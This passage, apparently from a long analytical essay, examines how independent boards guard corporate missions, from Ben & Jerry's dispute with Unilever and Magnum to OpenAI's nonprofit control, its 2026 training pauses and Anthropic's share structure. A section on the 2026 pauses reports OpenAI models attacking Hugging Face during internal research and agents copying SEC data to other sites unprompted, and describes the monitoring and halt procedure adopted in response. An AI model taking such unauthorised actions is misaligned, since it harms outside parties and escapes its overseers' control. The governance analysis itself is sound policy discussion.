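Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under license in Israel and the territories it occupies since the 1980s. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a nonprofit called the Oakland Institute, became chair of the independent board in 2018. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger kept selling there. He had little choice, because Israeli law prohibits companies from refusing customers based on where they live. Ben & Jerry's would probably have had to leave Israel altogether to stop sales in the settlements.

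On July 19, 2021, the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. It also said that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had inserted that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the sentence did not reflect its position. The board had the authority to speak for the brand, but the people who ran the brand's website worked for the chief executive.

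Fried and Reiter argue that the decision was outside the mission the directors were supposed to guard. The priorities listed in 2000 included sustainable farming, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk. The charter called the mission "nonpartisan", and Ben & Jerry's had agreed to help Unilever sell its ice cream in Israel. But the mission statement that van den Hoek quotes also promises to help "eliminate injustices" in international communities and to support nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice. A director could have read the mission either way in good faith, which was a weakness of the agreement.

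The decision was expensive for Unilever. More than thirty American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six announced that they would sell Unilever securities. Customers organized boycotts, senators complained and investors sued. Fried and Reiter report that a rapid fall in the share price erased almost $10 billion in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022.

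Ben & Jerry's probably caused only part of this. Unilever had published disappointing results the same week, and one of the articles Fried and Reiter cite on the share price attributes its fall to rising commodity costs. New York State's pension fund, which announced one of the best-known divestments, held $111 million of Unilever's stock, less than 0.1% of the company. The Reuters headline they cite on Jope's retirement mentions a debacle involving the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor, Nelson Peltz. Peltz had advised Jope to end the boycott, so his involvement and the Ben & Jerry's dispute were not entirely separate causes, but nobody can say how many of the billions lost were due to Ben & Jerry's directors.

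### How Unilever overruled the board

In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by Zinger. The settlement gave him ownership of the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the occupied territories, including the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. He no longer needed a license, so the board could no longer stop him by blocking one. The directors of The Times could veto the sale of their newspapers, but the Ben & Jerry's directors had no clear power to veto the sale of part of their business.

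The directors sued in July, after the transfer had closed. In a separate case brought by Unilever's investors, a judge later took a narrow view of the board's power. According to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*, she ruled that Unilever did not have to tell investors about the board's 2020 resolution because Unilever still had operational control over whether to carry it out.

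The directors did win some concessions. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, with Unilever's consent. It later promised $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers. But Unilever rejected Mittal's choices for the first $2.5 million payment, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable.

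A second lawsuit followed in November 2024. The directors accused Unilever of blocking the company's statements about Gaza, and later about Donald Trump, and of failing to make the promised payments. Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, left in March 2025. The directors said Unilever had ousted him for supporting the company's activism, and Unilever said he had resigned voluntarily. Either way, the 2000 agreement let Unilever remove a chief executive after consulting a committee of the board, so a parent that disliked the mission could replace the person carrying it out.

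Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025, after 47 years, saying the independence Unilever had promised was gone. Cohen stayed to campaign for the company's sale to investors who shared its values. Fortune (2026) reports that he has called for a boycott of Ben & Jerry's and has threatened to extend it to the parent company's other brands.

### A new owner removes the directors

Unilever had announced in March 2024 that it would turn its ice cream brands into a separate company, and it completed the spin-off in December 2025. The new parent, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, quickly changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws, which Unilever had not done in four years of fighting. The new bylaws limited independent directors to nine years and counted the years they had already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent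 directors resigned instead of signing.

BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that the former directors call this a purge, while Unilever calls it a lawful application of the governance rules. In a statement quoted in VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*, the company describes the changes as "wholly aligned with the merger agreement". Nine-year limits are common on corporate boards and can bring in fresh views. But a limit that immediately removes the parent's main opponent has the same effect as dismissing her, and under the charter only her fellow directors could dismiss her.

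On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. Inklebarger (2026), in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, quotes his finding that the board's powers "are limited and outlined exhaustively" and do not include suing on the company's behalf. The directors therefore could not use the right to a court order in the 2000 agreement, because it belonged to the company, which they did not run.

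The claims over the missed payments survived. The directors can also challenge the new eligibility rules, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), and Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant. Mittal has brought a separate defamation suit in San Francisco, which both companies have asked the court to dismiss.

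Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors five days after the ruling. *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that they have backgrounds in environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech. Cohen says the company appointed them improperly, while a spokesperson told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the appointments followed the merger agreement. If the parent effectively chose the new directors, they have reason to wonder how long they would keep their seats after defying it, even if they care about the mission as much as the old ones did.

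The company also plans to replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, its charity. Unilever stopped funding the foundation in June 2025, saying the trustees resisted basic oversight. In July 2026 the foundation warned that its operations were at risk, although Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

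### Was the board resilient?

Van den Hoek's verdict is more favorable than this ending suggests. Formal control, such as the right to fill most of the board's seats, proved "surprisingly resilient" in preserving the social mission and was far more effective than contractual promises. Vetoes worded in general terms and mission statements in a charter gave limited protection in practice.

The note appeared in spring 2025, several months before Magnum removed the directors. By April 2026 corporate lawyers were asking whether the structure "was ever built to last", according to Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026). Still, van den Hoek was right about the period the note covers. Unilever lost money, faced senators and pension funds, and fought two lawsuits with its subsidiary's directors, yet it did not remove Mittal. It presumably would have done so in 2021 if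 it had been free to choose the board.

Keeping their seats let the directors go on objecting and gave them enough bargaining power to win a settlement, but they could not decide what happened in Israel, because Unilever owned the assets. The court has not yet decided whether their hold on the seats was legally strong. If it strikes down the term limits, the directors' formal rights were sound and Magnum violated them. If it upholds the limits, a parent could have ended the board's independence at any time by rewriting the bylaws, and the twenty quiet years depended partly on Unilever's restraint.

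### The argument for a kill switch

Fried and Reiter draw a harsher lesson from Ben & Jerry's, their main evidence that mission guardians can do too much as well as too little. The directors hurt Unilever's investors. They also defeated their own purpose, because Zinger, whose license was about to expire, ended up owning the business permanently. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble" and see it again in the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

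Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers. He doesn't say which dispute it was or which side he worked for. This is no reason to dismiss his argument, but readers should know that he has had a professional role in the events he is judging.

One proposed remedy is a kill switch, a rule that lets a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians or end their powers. Anthropic has such a rule. Since bonuses can't reward guardians for doing the job well, somebody has to be able to remove them when they do it badly. The large majority requirement prevents a few impatient investors from using the switch over an ordinary disagreement. The threat of removal should deter guardians from extreme decisions, so investors may never need to use it.

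In September 2026 Magnum said Mittal had been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal's lawsuit accuses the companies of vilifying her for supporting Palestinian rights. If Magnum's account is accurate, the old rules gave the owner no direct way to remove an abusive chair unless her colleagues agreed. If it isn't, an owner with the power to remove the chair could have used the same accusations to get rid of someone who was doing her job of protecting the mission.

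Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes guardians more timid. But they expect investors not to use it when humanity is really in danger, because a large majority would be unlikely to oppose the guardians and investors would fear public criticism or government intervention. This is plausible if everyone can see the danger, but less so if the danger is uncertain and would fall mostly on people other than the investors.

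Suppose a lab worth $500 billion could gain $50 billion by releasing a model that has a 2% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The investors can lose no more than the value of the lab, so their expected loss is $10 billion and their expected net gain is $40 billion. The expected damage to everyone is $100 billion, twice the gain. Guardians who blocked the release would be right, and investors who thought only of their own money would vote to remove them.

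A shareholder kill switch over independent directors also works differently in a subsidiary. Anthropic has many shareholders, who would have to agree before using it. If Ben & Jerry's had had one, Unilever, its only shareholder, could have used it alone, and the independent directors would have become advisers. An acquired lab would need to give the power to someone other than its parent, such as an arbitrator who could remove directors for stated kinds of misconduct. Alternatively, the parent could remove directors, but only with a year's notice, so that it could replace bad ones without using the threat of removal to force through a particular release.

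The claim of double trouble also needs qualification. The directors didn't achieve quite the opposite of what they wanted, since Zinger did not get the English trademarks and the directors won promises of money for Palestinian farmers. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. Some investors also object to the board's removal. Whitney Nguyen of the investment firm NorthStar told Reuters that Magnum had dismantled the social mission, which for investors "is the brand equity", according to Fortune.

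The sample is a bigger problem. Fried and Reiter say that only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have had guardians who could override investors for a mission sharply opposed to investors' interests. This leaves out the independent directors of The Times and the trustees of Reuters, who could also overrule owners on some matters. Neither group caused a disaster for investors. Perhaps editorial independence conflicts less with profit than a boycott does, or perhaps narrower powers gave those guardians fewer chances to do harm. If the second explanation is right, a company could limit the risk by narrowing guardians' powers instead of installing a kill switch.

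### Does ice cream politics say anything about AI safety?

An AI lab would face much the same legal problems. Its independent directors would need the right to sue, a veto over asset sales, and protection against new eligibility rules. The Ben & Jerry's directors appear to have had none of these in a clear enough form, even though their terms were unusually generous.

The risk that independent directors will choose badly is harder to apply to an AI lab. The directors of Ben & Jerry's had to decide which injustices an ice cream company should oppose, and reasonable people disagree about that. A lab's board that only applied a written test could still be wrong, or stretch the test to cover its own causes, but a judge or arbitrator could check its decision against the test.

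Independent directors at an AI company might also get more support from government. States used their laws to punish Unilever for its subsidiary's boycott, whereas California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. But governments don't always favor caution, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

An AI lab's board would have a harder time in other ways. Ben & Jerry's was a small part of Unilever, which could tolerate its independence for twenty years. Google's AI models affect its search engine, its cloud business and its share price, so an independent board at DeepMind might have blocked something important to Google within months. Delay would also matter more, because a lab's directors might have only a few days to stop a release. Unilever needed almost a year to find a way around the Ben & Jerry's board's decision, and the ice cream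 stayed on sale in the meantime.

Better evidence would come from sales in which the buyer gave independent people a veto over something specific and later had a strong reason to want that power back. Fried and Reiter discuss two other companies with guardians, the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, but these are poor tests. Hershey is controlled by a trust that supports a school, and Novo Nordisk by a foundation whose work includes funding medical research. Both need the company's profits to do their work, so they rarely have to choose between their mission and making money.

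Sales of nonprofit hospitals look more useful because buyers often promise to keep an emergency department open or to treat patients who can't pay, and it is fairly easy to check whether they did. Keeping an unprofitable department open costs money every year, and closing it can put lives at risk. Researchers could compare hospitals where an independent local board had to approve a closure, hospitals where only a state official could object, and hospitals where nobody could. They would have to start from a list of sales rather than news reports, because a board that quietly persuades an owner to keep its promise gets much less attention than one that ends up in court.

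## Can a nonprofit parent control a commercial lab?

At OpenAI, a nonprofit controls a company whose investors want profit. This reverses the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's, where the independent directors worked inside a subsidiary of a profit-seeking owner. The nonprofit's directors choose their own successors, so shareholders cannot vote them out. In November 2023 they dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was reinstated, and most of the directors had agreed to leave the board.

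### The capped-profit company

OpenAI still depended on donations after its founders failed to agree on a for-profit company. In 2019 its board created a subsidiary that could sell equity, moved the business and all the staff into it, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary. Fried and Reiter conclude that these directors appear to have had no obligation except to pursue the nonprofit's mission of building AGI that is safe and benefits everyone. OpenAI warned investors in writing that they might lose their entire investment and would be wise to view it "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft eventually held 49% of the subsidiary and committed up to $13 billion, but had no seat on the board.

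Investors also accepted a cap on their profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, puts it at up to a hundred times the money invested. A fund that put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the rest. A fund that had reached its cap would gain nothing from a gamble that might double OpenAI's profits, so the cap could in theory make investors more cautious. But investments rarely return a hundred times their cost, and below the cap an investor had the same interest in growth as any other shareholder.

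Microsoft's license excluded AGI, which the nonprofit kept for itself, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had achieved it. In principle, the board could cut off OpenAI's biggest investor from the most valuable technology by declaring that the company had achieved AGI.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left during the year. On November 17, four of the remaining six dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the chairman, resigned in protest. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

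Sutskever described the preparations for Altman's removal in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, relying heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had considered proposing the removal for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. A board that chooses its own members can protect a chief executive as well as a mission. The directors who wanted Altman out had a majority only because three colleagues had happened to leave.

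Investors had no vote, so they pressured the directors in other ways. Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital pushed for Altman's return. When the directors appointed another interim chief executive instead, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there and offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. On November 20, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned.

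Many employees also had money at stake. Thrive was preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times its $29 billion valuation earlier in the year. After the dismissal, some outside investors considered marking their OpenAI shares down to zero. Staff may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board had given them so little explanation.

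One executive told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company fail. According to Fried and Reiter, a director answered that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea, and practical obstacles prevented it. On November 22 the directors gave in and Altman returned. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Microsoft got the right to send an observer to board meetings.

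The directors' decision was valid, and they could have stood by it, but they would then have controlled a company with about 70 employees. The company also trained its models on Microsoft's computers. Altman once said OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access.

It's less clear that the directors were trying to enforce a safety commitment. Fried and Reiter think safety was at least part of the reason for the dismissal. OpenAI said in March 2024 that a law firm had reviewed the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also handled the dismissal badly, since they had not secured the support of Murati, the first person they named to replace Altman, and she signed the staff letter. The board might have met much less resistance if it had delayed one model and given a reason,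 instead of removing a popular leader without explaining why.

### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would keep a "significant" stake but no longer choose the board. Investors wanted simpler terms, and SoftBank had made some of its funding conditional on removing the profit cap.

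OpenAI could not on its own carry out its plan to end the nonprofit's control, because state attorneys general protect the assets of charities. The nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and operates mainly in California, so both states had a say. In May 2025, after talks with their attorneys general, OpenAI dropped the plan. The two states published their conditions in October, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Fried and Reiter describe the new terms, using the company's charter and the states' documents.

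| Matter | Who decides or benefits | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company directors | The Foundation appoints all of them and can remove any of them | Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the board in a year, but the Foundation fills the seats |
| Safety and security | Company directors, who must consider only the mission | The directors still have to judge what the mission requires |
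| Releasing a model | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt it, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds | The committee's full powers are not public |
| Changing the mission or selling major assets | The company needs the Foundation's consent | Covers only certain transactions |
| Profits | Foundation 26%, Microsoft 27%, other investors and staff 47% | No cap; the Foundation gets more shares if the company reaches a valuation target |

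The safety rule is much stronger than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who only have to weigh public benefit against profit. If OpenAI's directors delay a model because it is dangerous, an investor has no grounds to object that they ignored the cost.

The committee's power over releases is a reserved power, and the written procedures of Google, Microsoft and Meta include no equivalent. When the committee began in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member, as Fortune (2024) reported. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The attorneys general required that the committee remain part of the nonprofit and that its chair not sit on the company's board.

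The nonprofit gave up something valuable in exchange for its stake. Let *K* be the most that all investors together could have received under the old caps, and *V* the total profit that OpenAI ever pays out. Once *V* passed *K*, the nonprofit would have received all of the excess, *V* − *K*. It now receives 26% of *V*, leaving aside the extra shares and any later dilution. The old terms would have paid it more if

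*V* − *K* > 0.26*V*, which means *V* > *K*/0.74, or about 1.35*K*.

The nonprofit therefore does better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful, and worse if AGI makes the company as profitable as its founders imagined. It also lost some of its power over Microsoft. The October 2025 agreement requires an independent panel of experts to verify any claim that OpenAI has built AGI.

### The same people on both boards

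A parent can supervise a subsidiary only if someone at the parent is willing to disagree with the subsidiary. When the new structure began, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation could replace the company's directors if they made a reckless decision, but seven of the eight people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

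OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to keep the mission and the business together. The overlap lets the Foundation's directors hear about problems as soon as the company's directors do, whereas the independent directors at The Times and Dow Jones often did not hear that early. But a second board adds little protection if it consists of the same people, because they would be reviewing decisions they had already approved.

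The Foundation added a second outsider in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined its board and safety committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by results that outsiders can check.

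An independent-minded director may also matter because they could take the board to court. *Amoral Drift* notes that usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the board's duties, so employees, customers and members of the public usually cannot.

The attorneys general remain the main outside enforcers. They can apparently intervene if the Foundation keeps company directors who act against the mission, or if the safety committee neglects its work. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general would have the will, means or political influence to do so effectively. In 2025 OpenAI needed the states' approval, which the attorneys general could withhold. To enforce the terms now, they would have to learn that something was wrong and then prove that directors who have a wide choice of safety measures had acted against the mission.

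The Foundation's directors also have a reason to want profit, although they serve a charity. A delay that cost the company $10 billion would cost the Foundation $2.6 billion, which it could have spent on medical research or on protecting people from AI. A director could sincerely believe that releasing a model early would do more good than testing it further. This is harder to guard against than greed, because either choice could serve the Foundation's mission.

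### Who ordered the pauses in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal research. OpenAI stopped some experiments immediately. It later imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI disclosed this on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said that the work had caused "great cost and delays" and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

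The post presents the pause as the company's own decision and does not mention the safety committee. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, made the same announcement on social media. Under the new procedure, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams to suspicious activity. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they are supposed to stop the activity themselves.

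The second pause came in September. At a staff meeting, Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. In one case they had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Hours later the company said it had paused training of its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

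All the public evidence therefore suggests that management initiated both pauses. The committee may have pressed for them in private, but OpenAI's rules make it likely that executives acted first. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and the committee oversees those decisions.

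The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but in these incidents the models caused trouble before they were released. The attorneys general's terms also let the committee review how OpenAI develops models and require measures to reduce risk. Those measures might include stopping a training run, but the only stoppage the terms mention is halting a release.

Astra, the model that OpenAI released in early September, was a better test of the committee. On August 7 the company had decided that Astra might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, the committee has the final say on such releases. It evidently did not stop this one. It may have been satisfied with the new safeguards, but Kolter had not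 commented publicly on the summer's incidents, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the committee had set any conditions for its approval.

The government provided the clearest case in 2026 of someone outside management slowing an OpenAI release. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns and to let officials approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

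Labs without a nonprofit parent have also paused. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. OpenAI's structure may still have helped, since its directors could support an expensive pause without fearing that investors would sue them or vote them out. But executives at both companies also had business reasons to stop, because an AI agent that attacks other companies is a legal and commercial problem as well as a danger to the public.

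Executives can end a pause that they chose. The committee would matter most if they wanted to resume too early and it refused, but there is no public record of such a disagreement. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, safety staff whom OpenAI had fired, appealed to the committee and two other bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They warned that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. If they are right, the committee could lose one of its best sources of information about dangerous models, even though its formal powers would be unchanged.

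The committee also depends on the company's employees to test those models. In August the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Companies that foundations own

Few large American companies have nonprofit parents, but the structure is common in parts of Europe, especially Denmark, where foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Many of these companies are old and successful, which might suggest that OpenAI's arrangement can last.

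Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that Danish companies owned by foundations survived longer than others, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less. Part of the difference may come from selection, because founders tend to leave a company to a foundation once it is already doing well. *Amoral Drift* summarizes other studies that found these companies relatively profitable. Some of this research suggests that keeping a foundation's directors separate from the company's managers helps, which is a reason to worry about the overlap at OpenAI.

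But these studies measure whether companies survive and prosper, and most foundations need their companies to do both.

| Company | Who controls it | What the profits pay for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hershey | A charitable trust with about 80% of the votes | A school and its students |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most of the board | Medical research, hospitals and other charitable work |
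| Bosch | A trust with 93% of the votes | A separate charity, which owns about 94% of the equity |
| OpenAI | A foundation that appoints the whole board | Grants, although the mission may require giving up profit |

Fried and Reiter argue that the examples of Hershey and Novo Nordisk should not reassure OpenAI's investors. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep funding the school, which they would violate by letting the company sacrifice profit for another cause. One of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's stated aims is to give the company a stable basis for its business, and its other aims all cost money. OpenAI's mission, by contrast, could require the OpenAI Foundation to block the company's most profitable product.

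These foundations do use their power, but usually for commercial reasons. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, its foundation pushed for faster change on the board. The chairman and the other independent directors agreed to leave, and a former chief executive of the company took over as chairman. A foundation with a minority of the equity can therefore replace a large company's board without the resistance that OpenAI's directors met in 2023. This is easier because the other shareholders also want the company to do well.

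In 2002 Hershey's trustees tried to sell the company so that the school's money would not depend on chocolate. Residents of Hershey feared job losses, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, got a court order to stop the sale. The trustees gave up within weeks. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that abandoning the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. State officials can stop a nonprofit parent quickly when the decision is public and voters care about it, but they may be protecting the voters more than the mission. They would be much less likely to notice if OpenAI quietly weakened a safety test.

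At Bosch, a trust with no share of the profits controls the votes, and most of the profits go to a charity that can't vote. A similar structure might suit an AI lab. At OpenAI, the same directors oversee safety and decide how to spend the Foundation's money. Separating the two jobs would remove the temptation to approve a risky model in order to fund grants. It would not remove pressure from investors, which Bosch does not face because its only owners are the charity, the trust and the founder's family.

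### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to give up their social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each while it runs a clean factory. A bidder offers $110 because it plans to pollute, which will do $30 of damage per share to the public. A single owner who cared about the damage as much as the money would refuse. But somebody with one share in a million knows that their decision will hardly affect the outcome, so they take the extra $10. If everyone reasons this way, the bidder takes over the company. Directors who expect such a bid may have the factory pollute first to keep their jobs.

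OpenAI's structure blocks this kind of drift, because a bidder who bought every share outside the Foundation still could not appoint a director. *Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have defended themselves against the wrong people, and that the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own equity and whom the company can't do without. Its main example is the events at OpenAI in November 2023.

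The chapter describes two remedies. A lab could give staff more shares if it met its safety goals, but somebody would have to measure safety, and a danger might not appear until years after staff received the shares. A lab could also pay its staff and suppliers in cash raised by selling bonds, which it would not have to repay if it kept its social promises. Too few investors would buy these bonds to fund a frontier lab.

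The events of 2024 and 2025 also fit the theory. SoftBank could not vote against the profit cap, but it could withhold funding while the cap remained, and OpenAI removed the cap.

The best reply is that the drift stopped where someone outside OpenAI had the legal power to stop it. Investors got rid of the cap, but the attorneys general made OpenAI keep the nonprofit in control and strengthened its safety committee. The chapter appeared before this, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. Its claim that drift may be inevitable therefore looks too strong, at least for commitments that a company can't change without a public official's consent.

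Staff with equity don't always press for speed either. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Employees can threaten to leave if the company moves too fast, just as they can if a board slows it down. How they use this power depends on what they believe about the danger, and those beliefs seem to have changed a good deal since 2023.

Reasons other than money could also make OpenAI's directors less willing to restrain the company. Fried and Reiter doubt that the board will try anything like the 2023 dismissal soon, partly because rivals have caught up and could take over whatever OpenAI abandoned. Outsiders cannot tell a board that accepts this argument from one that has given in to investors.

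Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI to sell shares to the public eventually. The Foundation would not lose control just by owning a smaller percentage of the company, because it keeps its majority in the election of directors as long as it holds one share of a special class. The practical pressures on the board could change more. Employees could sell their shares on any trading day instead of waiting for a buyer like Thrive, so a board decision would be less likely to take away their only chance to sell. But they would also see the share price fall each time the committee delayed a model.

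## Can founders and trustees check each other?

OpenAI's nonprofit and its company share most of their directors, so neither board is well placed to stop the other. Anthropic has divided power between trustees and founders. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company but elect most of its directors, while seven founders hold a majority of the vote on most other shareholder matters. In theory, the trustees can restrain reckless founders through the board, and the founders can refuse to go along if the trustees act foolishly. How well this works depends on which decisions need both groups' consent.

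### Five classes of shares

The founders got their majority when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the first public draft of the prospectus, describes five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg points out that only one was for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
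| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

A founder's voting power usually shrinks as the company sells more stock. The single Class F share avoids this because its weight is fixed. Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute it, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of Anthropic before the listing, according to a report relayed in Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026). A delay that cost the company $10 billion would cost him about $200 million.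 He therefore stands to lose even less money than Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, whether he is cautious or reckless.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%. Neither company can cast votes, but their Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares if they sell them to an unaffiliated buyer.

They have other ways to influence the company. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, though this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Holding back a model for several months could therefore reduce the money available to train the next one. The public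 offering makes this less urgent, because Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales and owes about $71 billion under its contracts in the twelve months from September 2026.

### How the founders vote their share

The Class F share belongs to a company whose first members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic told Dina (2026) that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

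While all seven remain, four of them can decide how to use 50.1% of the general vote. If a majority of the remaining founders can't agree, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A votes. Let *a* be the fraction of Class A votes in favor of a proposal. The total in favor is then

0.499*a* + 0.501*a* = *a*,

so ordinary shareholders decide the matter as if the founders' share did not exist. This gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences in private.

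The founders' extra votes lapse when fewer than three of them remain. With only three left, two people could direct a majority of the general vote. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. Ordinary shareholders would also gain power at that point, because they would elect the directors the Trust doesn't choose.

The general vote fills three of the board's seven seats, so the founders can choose those directors without anyone else's support. The Trust fills the other four, but Zinner notes that one of the four needs an additional approval. The Trust can therefore fill only three seats on its own, which makes its majority less secure than the usual description suggests.

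### If the trustees want to stop a release

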